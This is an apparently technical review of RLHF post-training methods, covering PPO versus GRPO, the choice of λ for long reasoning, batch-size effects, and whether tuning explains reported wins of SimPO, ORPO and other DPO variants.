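None of these studies gave offline DPO as much computing time as its online rival, so they don't show how the two compare at equal compute. Fresh responses may also help less in some settings. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), an online method did slightly worse than the best offline ones on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, despite using 46 times the computing time, but came first on a model with 1.5 billion. In *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026), GRPO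 and an offline method that uses similar group comparisons performed differently when the reward combined several components, but not when it was a single score for the search results.

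## Do methods without a critic beat a well-tuned PPO?

GRPO, which tied with online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, has no critic. Open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). Some of the best-known evidence against the critic comes from comparisons in which PPO ran with an unsuitable value of λ. With better values, PPO usually catches up, and which method does better then depends on the batch size and the task.

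### The case against PPO's machinery

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that the destructively noisy updates PPO guards against are rarely a problem in RLHF. In games and robotics, policies start from random parameters, and updates can be noisy enough to ruin them. PPO's critic reduces that noise but adds errors of its own. After SFT, a language model already writes sensible text, and usually only a few next tokens are likely. In one Llama model, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the 16 most likely had more than 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The researchers reasoned that the noise must be small, so reducing it further isn't worth the critic's errors.

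They then tested parts of PPO separately, using Llama-7B and Anthropic's dialogue data. They trained with λ at 1.0, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell with each reduction, as PPO relied more on its critic. Clipping affected less than 5% of a typical batch, and removing it either made no difference or helped slightly. They also considered it unnecessary to treat each token as a separate action, because the reward model scores only complete responses.

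This led them to compare increasingly simple methods. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with λ = 1 and without clipping or the probability ratio. It still trains a critic, but only as a reward baseline. REINFORCE and RLOO drop the critic. REINFORCE here uses a running average as its reward baseline. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs on 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's own summaries or preferred responses.

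| Method | Critic? | Summaries (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | No | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but dropping the critic seems to explain little of that gap. On Llama, 20.3 of the 32.1 points come from switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient, and both use a critic. Replacing the critic with a running average adds only 3.0 points on Llama, 1.5 on Pythia dialogue and 0.3 on summaries. With 1,000 prompts, differences that small could be due to chance.

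The gap of 7.3 to 11.8 points between vanilla policy gradient and RLOO is the better evidence against the critic. λ can't explain it, since vanilla policy gradient already uses λ = 1. But RLOO drew four responses to each prompt, which takes more sampling time, and some of its lead may come from the extra responses.

### How well was that PPO tuned?

The training details omit the λ used for the PPO row, but it was probably below 1. With λ = 1, PPO differs from vanilla policy gradient mainly in clipping and the probability ratio, which Ahmadian and colleagues found to matter little, so these differences could hardly explain a 20-point drop on Llama. If λ was below 1, the headline comparison used a PPO setting that the researchers' own sweep had shown to be worse.

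The Llama PPO run also appears to have gone wrong. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Someone whose job was to develop PPO would probably have investigated why the responses were so short. PPO's win rate was about half of DPO's, whereas Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both found that PPO did at least as well as DPO on data from the same source.

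The learning-rate search was also slightly uneven, with three rates for RLOO and two for PPO. This probably didn't affect the comparison, because RLOO's extra option was the highest rate and every method ended up with the lowest, 0.000001. Since the lowest rate was best in both searches, an even lower one might have been better for either method.

Ahmadian and colleagues made a good case that simple methods work well in RLHF and that λ should be high. Their results are much weaker evidence of how RLOO compares with a well-tuned PPO.

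### What λ does to a distant reward

The choice of λ matters far more in long reasoning, where a response can run to thousands of tokens and the only reward comes at the end. GAE multiplies each later TD error by λ once for every token in between, so a token $n$ tokens before the end gets only $\lambda^n$ of the final reward directly.

| λ | 100 tokens before the end | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
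|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.999888 | 99% | 89% | 41% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The critic's predictions supply the rest. With a perfect critic, this would lose nothing, because the prediction a few tokens later would already reflect whether the response was heading for a right answer. With an imperfect critic and λ = 0.95, the credit given to an early step in a long proof depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions over the next hundred tokens or so, and almost not at all directly on whether the final answer was correct.

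The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains why those guesses are likely to be poor. A reasoning model often reconsiders and may contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes it hard to predict the final reward from a partial response.

The supplement also compares GRPO with PPO directly, on the MATH benchmark with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. With λ = 0.95, which the team describes as the default in most open-source PPO implementations, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ = 1, it improved substantially and came close to GRPO.

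A researcher who had kept the default of 0.95 would have reported a clear win for GRPO, and nothing in the resulting table would have looked wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 0.95 was at or near the best value for KLQ on short summaries and dialogues. It is a bad choice for responses many times longer.

PPO and GRPO also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, so the penalties add up over a response, which the DeepSeek-AI team suspects discourages long answers. GRPO puts the penalty in its loss instead. If long reasoning helps, a standard PPO implementation could lose to GRPO partly because of this difference, which a programmer could remove without changing the critic.

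### PPO on long reasoning in 2025

Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), used plain PPO with λ = 1 and no KL penalty. It started from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model that DeepSeek had trained into a reasoning model with GRPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after about a tenth as many training steps. The two teams used different data and code, so this isn't a controlled test of the algorithms, but it does show that PPO can train a long-reasoning model without an elaborate recipe.

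Setting λ to 1 gives up most of a critic's benefit, because the critic then serves only as a reward baseline. Two groups at ByteDance tried to repair the critic instead. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, blamed PPO's failures on a badly initialized critic and on the final reward fading before it reaches early tokens. Their method, VC-PPO, trains the critic for a while before the first policy update. It also trains the critic with λ = 1, so that the final reward reaches every token undiminished, but uses a lower λ for the policy's advantages to reduce noise.

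Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built on this in *VAPO*, which adjusts the policy's λ to the length $H$ of each response:

$$\lambda(H) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

A larger α means less reliance on the critic. With α = 0.5, λ is 0.998 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. In both cases the first token gets about 14% of the final reward directly, so the reward signal no longer vanishes in long responses.

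On AIME 2024, VAPO, a modified version of PPO, reached about 60% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, had reached 50%, and plain PPO only about 5%. A paper could have reported that DAPO beat PPO by about 45 points or lost to it by about 10, depending on which version of PPO it used as the baseline. This reversal is larger than the one Xu and colleagues produced on programming problems.

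VAPO's 10-point lead isn't all due to the critic, however. It also adopted DAPO's looser clipping and added a loss that trains the model to imitate correct responses. A critic-free method with the same additions might have closed part of the gap.

### A narrow range near λ = 1

DeepSeek's test compared only two values of λ, and another value might have done better than both. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) compared λ = 0.999888 with λ = 1 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They chose 0.999888 so that the first token of an 8,192-token response would keep 40% of the final reward. The lower value gave clearly higher rewards, both with an ordinary critic and with one that could see the correct answer.

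An ordinary sweep would miss this. Someone who tried 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would find that 1 was best and stop, although the whole useful range for long responses lies between 0.99 and 1. The difference is also larger than it looks. Responses in this experiment had at most 6,144 tokens, so the first token of the longest ones received about half of the final reward and depended on the critic for the rest.

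This was a side experiment with two seeds on one set of tasks, and it measured reward during training. Wei and colleagues found no such benefit on simulated control tasks, where PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a version that kept about half of the reward at the start. They didn't try λ = 1 with language models, so both results could be right. We can no longer safely assume that PPO with λ = 1 is well tuned, though it is too early to treat 0.999888 as the correct setting.

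The main experiments in *Le Critique* all used λ = 1, so they may understate what a critic can do. Venkatraman and colleagues compared GRPO's group average with an ordinary critic and found that neither was better on every task. The critic did better on Reasoning Gym, slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and much worse on Sudoku, which the model solved one cell per turn.

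The Sudoku result may reflect how the critic was trained more than how useful a critic can be. The researchers started it with a random output layer and gave it only 20 updates before policy training began. They cite several earlier papers, including the two from ByteDance, in which longer critic pretraining helped significantly. A critic that could see the solved grid beat the group average, so a critic can work on Sudoku if its predictions are good enough.

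Their TETHER method combines the two approaches. It takes a weighted average of the critic's prediction and the average reward of the other responses, and adjusts the weight during training to best predict the rewards. TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. Compared with the group average, it did better on Reasoning Gym and formal proofs, the same on programs, and worse on Sudoku.

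### When a critic adds more noise than it removes

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, treat PPO and GRPO as two ends of one choice. PPO always trusts the critic, and GRPO always trusts an average of observed rewards. Which one is less noisy depends on how good the critic currently is, and a standard statistic, explained variance, measures this:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

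Here $R$ is the reward and $V$ is the critic's prediction. Suppose half of the responses earn 1 and half earn 0, so the variance of the rewards is 0.25. If the critic's errors have a variance of 0.20, the explained variance is 0.2 and the critic helps. If its errors have a variance of 0.30, the explained variance is −0.2 and a plain average would be better.

EVPO computes explained variance for each batch and uses the critic when that value is positive and the average when it isn't. In theory, this always picks whichever gives less noisy advantages, provided the estimate of explained variance is accurate, but that doesn't guarantee a better final model.

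| Task | Before training | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing a box to a target) | 13.9% | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid) | 13.3% | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (buying a described product) | 2.5% | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 33.2% | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

The models were Qwen2.5 7B for mathematics and Qwen2.5 3B for the other tasks. PPO, again with λ = 1, beat GRPO by 11 to 38 points on the three multi-turn tasks. On mathematics, GRPO led by 0.6 points, or three more correct answers out of 512, where the 512 answers were all to the same 32 problems.

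This time the critic-free method was at a disadvantage. Pan and colleagues chose each task's learning rate based on how much PPO improved on the untrained model, then used that rate for GRPO too. On Sokoban, they also trained PPO and EVPO for 500 steps and GRPO for 400. GRPO finished only 1.7 points above the untrained model there, so it had learned almost nothing. The cause could be a real weakness of GRPO on multi-turn tasks or a learning rate chosen for PPO.

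On Sokoban, the PPO critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps, and the policy learned slowly and erratically. PPO learned faster when the researchers trained the critic alone for 200 steps first, or ignored it for the first 50. Warming up the critic may therefore give PPO much of EVPO's advantage, which makes standard PPO a rather weak baseline for EVPO as well.

### The winner changes with the batch size

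Wei and colleagues ran the most careful comparison so far, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They gave the critic-based and critic-free versions the same starting model, the same number of responses per update and the same rule for updating the policy. That rule replaces PPO's clipping and ignores tokens whose probability has fallen below half or risen above five times its original value. Because the two versions differ mainly in how they compute advantages, the experiment tests the critic rather than PPO as most libraries ship it.

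For mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 10,000 problems with three seeds, and accuracy was averaged over five benchmarks. For a longer task, Qwen3.5-4B was trained to complete jobs in a computer terminal over up to 64 turns. PPO used VAPO's length-dependent λ, with different values of α.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 (heavy reliance on the critic) | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 (light reliance) |
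|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
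| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO leads with small batches, and GRPO catches up as batch size grows. On mathematics, PPO is ahead by 1.9 points with 16 responses per update and α = 0.5, while GRPO is ahead by 2.0 points with 1,024 responses and α = 0.1. A paper that tested only one of these combinations could in good faith report a lead for either method, depending on which combination it tested. With a large batch and a sensible α, the two methods tie.

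The explanation is that more responses reduce noise but not systematic error. Wei and colleagues measured how closely an update points in the direction that would actually raise the reward fastest, with 1 for a perfect match. For a batch of $B$ responses, this is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the match that a method would reach with unlimited responses and $\nu$ measures its noise. Suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$, while PPO's critic lowers the noise to 1,000 but its errors lower $c$ to 0.8. With 100 responses, PPO scores 0.24 and GRPO 0.16. With 10,000, GRPO scores 0.85 and PPO 0.76. They cross at about 4,300.

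Measurements on two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot, fit this formula well. GRPO's noise rose with the number of actions per attempt (for the robot, from 144 at 5 actions to 4,032 at 200), so longer tasks should need larger batches before GRPO catches up. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at 4 attempts per update when each attempt had 5 actions, but only at 65,536 when each had 200. The terminal runs didn't include these measurements, so the only evidence for this mechanism there is that the scores follow a similar pattern.

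This also helps explain the large gap that Pan and colleagues found between PPO and GRPO on Sokoban. They used 128 attempts per update, a small batch for a multi-turn task, and a critic should help most in that setting. The learning rate may also have contributed to the gap.

### Was this comparison fair to GRPO?

In the language-model runs, Wei and colleagues used an actor learning rate of 0.000001 at every batch size, taken from earlier work. They tuned the critic separately, in a small search over two learning rates and two settings for the number of passes. Noisy updates usually call for smaller steps, so GRPO might have lost less ground with small batches if its learning rate had been lower there. Wei and colleagues cite work in which adjusting the learning rate made results less dependent on batch size. Their findings therefore describe what happens when someone changes the batch size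 but not the learning rate, which is common, rather than how the methods compare when each is at its best.

The critics also received information that the policy did not: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the hidden tests and the target state on terminal tasks. GRPO could use this information only through the reward. Removing it from the critics in mathematics changed average scores by at most 0.3 points, but nobody ran that check on the terminal tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues found that giving a critic the answer helped most on Sudoku, their longest multi-turn task, so some of PPO's lead on terminal tasks could come from the extra information.

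Each terminal result also comes from a single training run. The differences of 2.9 to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes are large compared with the variation between repeated evaluations, but repeated evaluations don't measure how much a second training run would have differed.

### Is a critic worth its cost?

Many people who choose GRPO would accept that PPO can match it. They argue that a critic takes up memory, has to be trained and needs someone who knows how to tune it, so the method without one is better when scores are equal. The DeepSeek-AI team drew this conclusion after finding that PPO with λ = 1 nearly matched GRPO.

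Training with a critic takes more hardware, since the critic is usually about as large as the policy. On Reasoning Gym, Venkatraman and colleagues used two eight-GPU machines for GRPO and four for the versions with a critic. On Sudoku they used four and six. They matched the number of responses rather than the compute, so they didn't use the extra machines to give GRPO larger batches, which it seems to need. Blended methods don't avoid the hardware requirement either, since EVPO and TETHER both keep a critic in memory throughout.

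Yet a critic can also save compute, because it lets the model learn more from each response. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored 33.8 and took about 91 GPU-hours, by Wei and colleagues' estimate. GRPO needed 512 responses and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. The PPO figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which several runs shared. Counting all of it toward one run would bring PPO to about 141 GPU-hours, still well under half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 responses, the methods tied and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute.

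The expertise PPO requires is harder to measure. Researchers went through many failed runs to learn that λ = 0.95 fails on long responses, but now anyone can just change the setting. Other work still has to be done, such as pretraining the critic and choosing its learning rate. GRPO needs less of this work, but it can go wrong too. It divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which is fairly harmless when answers are simply right or wrong but can magnify trivial differences when rewards are continuous. On one version of the pendulum task, this division made GRPO perform worse than the variant without it.

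GRPO is a sensible default for single-turn problems with automatic checks and large batches, because it scores the same as PPO and takes less compute to run. A paper that recommends GRPO for this reason should report GPU-hours and tuning effort alongside the scores. For long agent tasks, where every attempt ties up a sandbox and may take dozens of turns, PPO can be the method that needs fewer resources.

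## Do the variants of DPO beat a well-tuned DPO?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for DPO's loss, and the papers that introduce them usually report a win over DPO. Two large studies from 2026 compared many of these losses and concluded that the choice matters little. They based this conclusion on very different evidence, since one study searched for good settings for every method and the other tuned none of them.

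### What the variants change

The best-known variants each change one or more parts of DPO's loss.

| Variant | What it does differently from DPO |
|---|---|
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | Aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | Drops the reference model, averages log probabilities over the tokens of a response, and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin γ |
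| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | Needs no pairs, only responses marked good or bad, and pushes the good ones above a threshold and the bad ones below it |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | Drops the reference model, compares the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the two responses, and adds ordinary SFT on the chosen one |

SimPO's loss, for example, is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

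where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response.

Most of these losses contain a β, but it doesn't mean the same thing in each. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and training has raised the log probability of each chosen token by 0.05 relative to the rejected ones. DPO sums the log probabilities over the tokens, so the gap between the responses is 10, and β = 0.1 scales it to 1. SimPO averages them, so the gap is 0.05, and scaling it to 1 takes β = 20. Using the same β for both methods therefore produces very different losses.

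### How the SimPO paper tuned both sides

Meng, Xia and Chen (*SimPO*, 2024) compared their method with DPO and seven other losses. They warned that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two ways. For the "Base" models, they ran SFT on public data and then trained on UltraFeedback. For the "Instruct" models, they took finished chat models and trained them on their own responses, ranked by a reward model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. R-DPO is DPO with a length penalty.

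| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 6.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | 4.4 |

The other six baselines, including IPO, KTO and ORPO, scored below DPO in all four settings. That is a poor result for the variants, and it comes from researchers with no particular interest in defending DPO.

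The search was more even than in most papers that introduce a method. Meng and colleagues tried the same four learning rates, from 0.0000003 to 0.000001, for every method. They also tried three values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. If they ran every combination, SimPO had 48 tries and DPO had 12. Under the normal distribution used earlier, the extra tries would raise SimPO's expected best score by about 0.6 standard deviations, or 1.2 points if the standard deviation across configurations is 2 points. This is too small to explain SimPO's leads of 3.8 to 6.4 points. DPO had one advantage, since the researchers chose the sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base by testing DPO, then used it for every method.

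The range of the search is a bigger worry than its size. Meng and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. They noticed that a smaller β could improve AlpacaEval 2 scores on Mistral-Base, but they didn't try DPO below 0.01 in the main search. Their appendix lists the best settings for SimPO but not for the baselines, so readers can't check whether DPO's best β was at the edge of its range.

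Baselines also tend to get less proofreading. The paper's table of losses prints one term of KTO with the wrong sign, so anyone who implemented KTO from that table would train the model to make bad responses more likely. The code used in the paper was probably right, since the KTO models did improve on SFT. Two tables of the Llama-3-Base results also assign the same three AlpacaEval scores to three baselines in different orders.

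### What the later SimPO experiments add

In July 2024 Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct comparison, using a better reward model to rank the training responses. DPO's length-adjusted score rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, higher than SimPO's score with the old rankings. SimPO's rose to 53.7%, but without the length adjustment the two methods tied at 47.5%. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by 1.3 points and was level with IPO. The researchers concluded that a strong starting model and better data shrink the differences between algorithms. SimPO now used β = 10 and γ = 3, far outside the original search range, so its inventors were still learning how to tune it.

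SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score also depended heavily on the learning rate. Halving the rate from 0.000001 cut the score from 53.7% to 44.6%, below DPO's 48.2%. But the lower rate left the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics at 77.0%, close to the 78.5% it had before training, while the higher rate reduced it to 57.4%. DPO lowered mathematics accuracy about as much as SimPO did in this setting.

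Another added experiment tested whether SimPO's ideas improve DPO. Averaging over tokens raised DPO from 15.1% to 21.0% on Mistral-Base, nearly level with SimPO's 21.5%, so most of SimPO's lead on this model came from the averaging, not from dropping the reference model. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowered DPO from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger length gap between chosen and rejected responses in the Mistral-Base data. The right β also changes when DPO averages over tokens, and they don't say whether they retuned it.

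### A wider search for eight methods

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, who had updated DPO's reference model during training, later compared the variants more thoroughly. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026), they tuned DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and four other losses. Each run took one or two GPU-days, and all the runs together took about 651.

ORPO and a related method, ASFT, were designed to replace SFT, so they normally start from a base model and train on an SFT term and a preference term together. To make the methods comparable, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method a separate SFT stage and removed the SFT term from ORPO and ASFT. With Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback, this raised ORPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. The choice of training stages alone determined which method ranked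 higher on this measure, although DPO still led on the unadjusted win rate and on Arena-Hard.

They also added a β parameter to ORPO and ASFT, which had none. In the main Llama 3.1 8B experiments, tuning β improved ORPO by another 3.5 points and ASFT by another 8.3. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. A paper that ran ASFT as published would have reported a very poor result for a method that needed one more parameter. However, these changes mean that the study compares improved versions of ORPO and ASFT rather than the originals.

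For most methods, the search covered at least six values of β and four learning rates. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on UltraChat (a large set of conversations) and preference training on UltraFeedback. The last column averages each method's three best configurations, so it depends less on one lucky run.

| Method | Compares the two responses directly? | Best win rate | Average of the three best |
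|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Yes | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| IPO | Yes | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | Yes | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| DPO | Yes | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| NCA | No | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| Cal-DPO | No | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| APO-Zero | No | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| ASFT | No | 20.8% | 20.3% |

ORPO ranks first among the top four methods when they are compared by their best run, but last when they are compared by their three best runs. The four are within 1.5 points of each other, and the choice of test questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.8 points.

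SimPO's lead over DPO is now 0.8 points, compared with 3.8 in Meng and colleagues' similar Llama-3-Base experiment. DPO's best β was 0.003 here and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried. Poor tuning of DPO could therefore explain much of SimPO's original lead. The two experiments used different versions of Llama 3, so the comparison isn't exact.

SimPO may still have some advantage over DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate and seven values of β for SimPO, compared with 18 configurations for DPO, yet SimPO led on Arena-Hard by 21.5% to 19.0%. It also had the highest Arena-Hard score on Mistral 7B. In mathematics, however, tuned DPO beat tuned SimPO with Qwen2.5-7B, answering 83.0% of GSM8K questions correctly against 78.9%, a gap many times larger than the variation between evaluation seeds.

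### Judging responses together or separately

The clearest difference that remained after tuning was between losses that compare the two responses and losses that score each one separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, all four methods that compare responses beat all four that don't, by 5.1 points on average. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a split this clean has a 1-in-70 chance of appearing at random. If the researchers noticed the pattern before testing it, 1 in 70 understates the probability of a chance result, but the same split appeared on all three measures with Mistral 7B.

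Their explanation is that some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response. Suppose the chosen response to a prompt scores 3 and the rejected one scores 2. A loss like DPO's depends only on the gap of 1. With β = 1, it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with a strength of 0.27. ASFT's loss is low only when the chosen score is above zero and the rejected score is below zero. It pushes the chosen score up with a strength of only 0.05 and the rejected score down with a strength of 0.88, although the ranking is already right. Training then uses some of the model's capacity to shift all of a prompt's scores up or down, which leaves less for pairs it still ranks wrongly.

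If this is right, the difference should be small both when the model has plenty of capacity and when it has too little to learn the hard pairs. On Reddit summaries, an easy task, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and APO-Zero, which scores each response separately, came first. With a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a hard task for its size, the groups also nearly tied on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced the pattern with tiny networks on artificial data. A gap appeared at three hidden units, but only when they built a preference for some prompts into the data, and it vanished in larger networks. The mechanism is plausible, but results from such small networks may not hold for Llama.

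The differences among IPO, SimPO, ORPO and DPO were much smaller, and none was best in every case. Good hyperparameters mattered more than the choice among these methods. DPO's best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, depending on the model and task.

### Twenty losses without tuning

For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li wrote OXRL, a shared code base with 51 algorithms, and made about 240 runs in roughly 235 GPU-hours, less than a sixtieth of the GPU-hours Gorbatovski and colleagues used. Li trained Qwen 2.5 chat models on grade-school mathematics and scored them on GSM8K.

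| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.5% | 33.8% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 52.2% | 51.2% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | – | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 85.8% |

SimPO ranks last of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, a difference Li attributes to scale. In a separate experiment at 1.5 billion, Li compared DPO with 19 variants, using five seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher, led by ORPO at 53.9%, and eight scored lower.

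With 19 comparisons, some variant will probably look better or worse by luck. If the tests were independent and all the methods were equal, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below 0.0026. ORPO's was 0.013. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. A less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, gives the same result.

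Li concluded that changing the loss adds about one percentage point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. The advice may be good, but the experiments support it less strongly than you would expect from the number of runs.

### Whose settings were they?

All the core methods, from SFT to online reinforcement learning, used a learning rate of 0.000001. Meng and colleagues had found that the best rate differs between preference methods and greatly affects the results. For SFT they used 0.00002, 20 times as high. Too low a rate could therefore explain SFT's tiny gain at 7 billion parameters. The runs were also short, at about 150 updates each judging by the listed batch sizes, so the scores may partly reflect how quickly training with each loss takes effect.

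OXRL ran SimPO with γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the same β it used for DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments, SimPO's best β was 20, the highest value they tried, while DPO's best on the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.1. OXRL's shared value therefore suited DPO but was at least 20 times too low for SimPO.

OXRL's settings change SimPO's loss substantially. A pair meets SimPO's margin when the average log probability of the chosen tokens exceeds that of the rejected ones by γ/β. This ratio was between 0.12 and 0.8 in Meng and colleagues' four main settings. In OXRL it was 5, which means that the chosen tokens have to be, on geometric average, about 148 times as likely as the rejected ones. SimPO also gives a pair less weight as the model learns it, but a low β mostly removes this effect. With β = 2 and γ = 1,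 the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 as the gap in average log probability grows from 0 to 1. With OXRL's settings, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so training still puts almost as much weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

SimPO's low scores are therefore poor evidence against it. Some of the deficit may be real, since SimPO also trailed DPO on GSM8K when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both, but the gap was 4 points rather than 11.5. AlphaPO, which also averages over tokens, came second to last in OXRL, and it too scored close to the other pairwise methods once Gorbatovski and colleagues had tuned it.

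SimPO's rise to first place at 7 billion parameters is odd, given that β stayed at 0.1. It depends on the rule the scoring program uses to find the answer in the model's text. With a looser rule, SimPO scores 81.0% and DPO 85.0%, and SimPO drops to fourth of the five methods. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found almost no difference. But the LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO, 18.04% and 6.90%, match those from the original full training runs to two decimal places. Two such matches would be a remarkable coincidence, and a mistake in setting up or recording the runs seems at least as likely.

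CISPO, a relative of GRPO, failed more plainly. At 0.5 billion parameters, it answered only two of 1,319 questions correctly (0.15%). The model had scored 19.6% before training, so a learning rate near zero would have kept it close to that score. In these runs, clipping affected 73% to 85% of the data, and the KL calculation returned "not a number", the result of invalid arithmetic. The cause is probably a bug or an unsuitable setting. Li marks the score as pathological but still counts the failure as evidence about how online methods should assign credit.

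### Seeds that changed nothing

After many of the runs had finished, Li discovered that the seeds had no effect on training for most methods. In distributed training, PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets the order of the data. It has its own seed, which stays at 0 unless the program changes it, and OXRL didn't. Runs with different seeds therefore used the same data in the same order and made identical updates. For example, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% three times.

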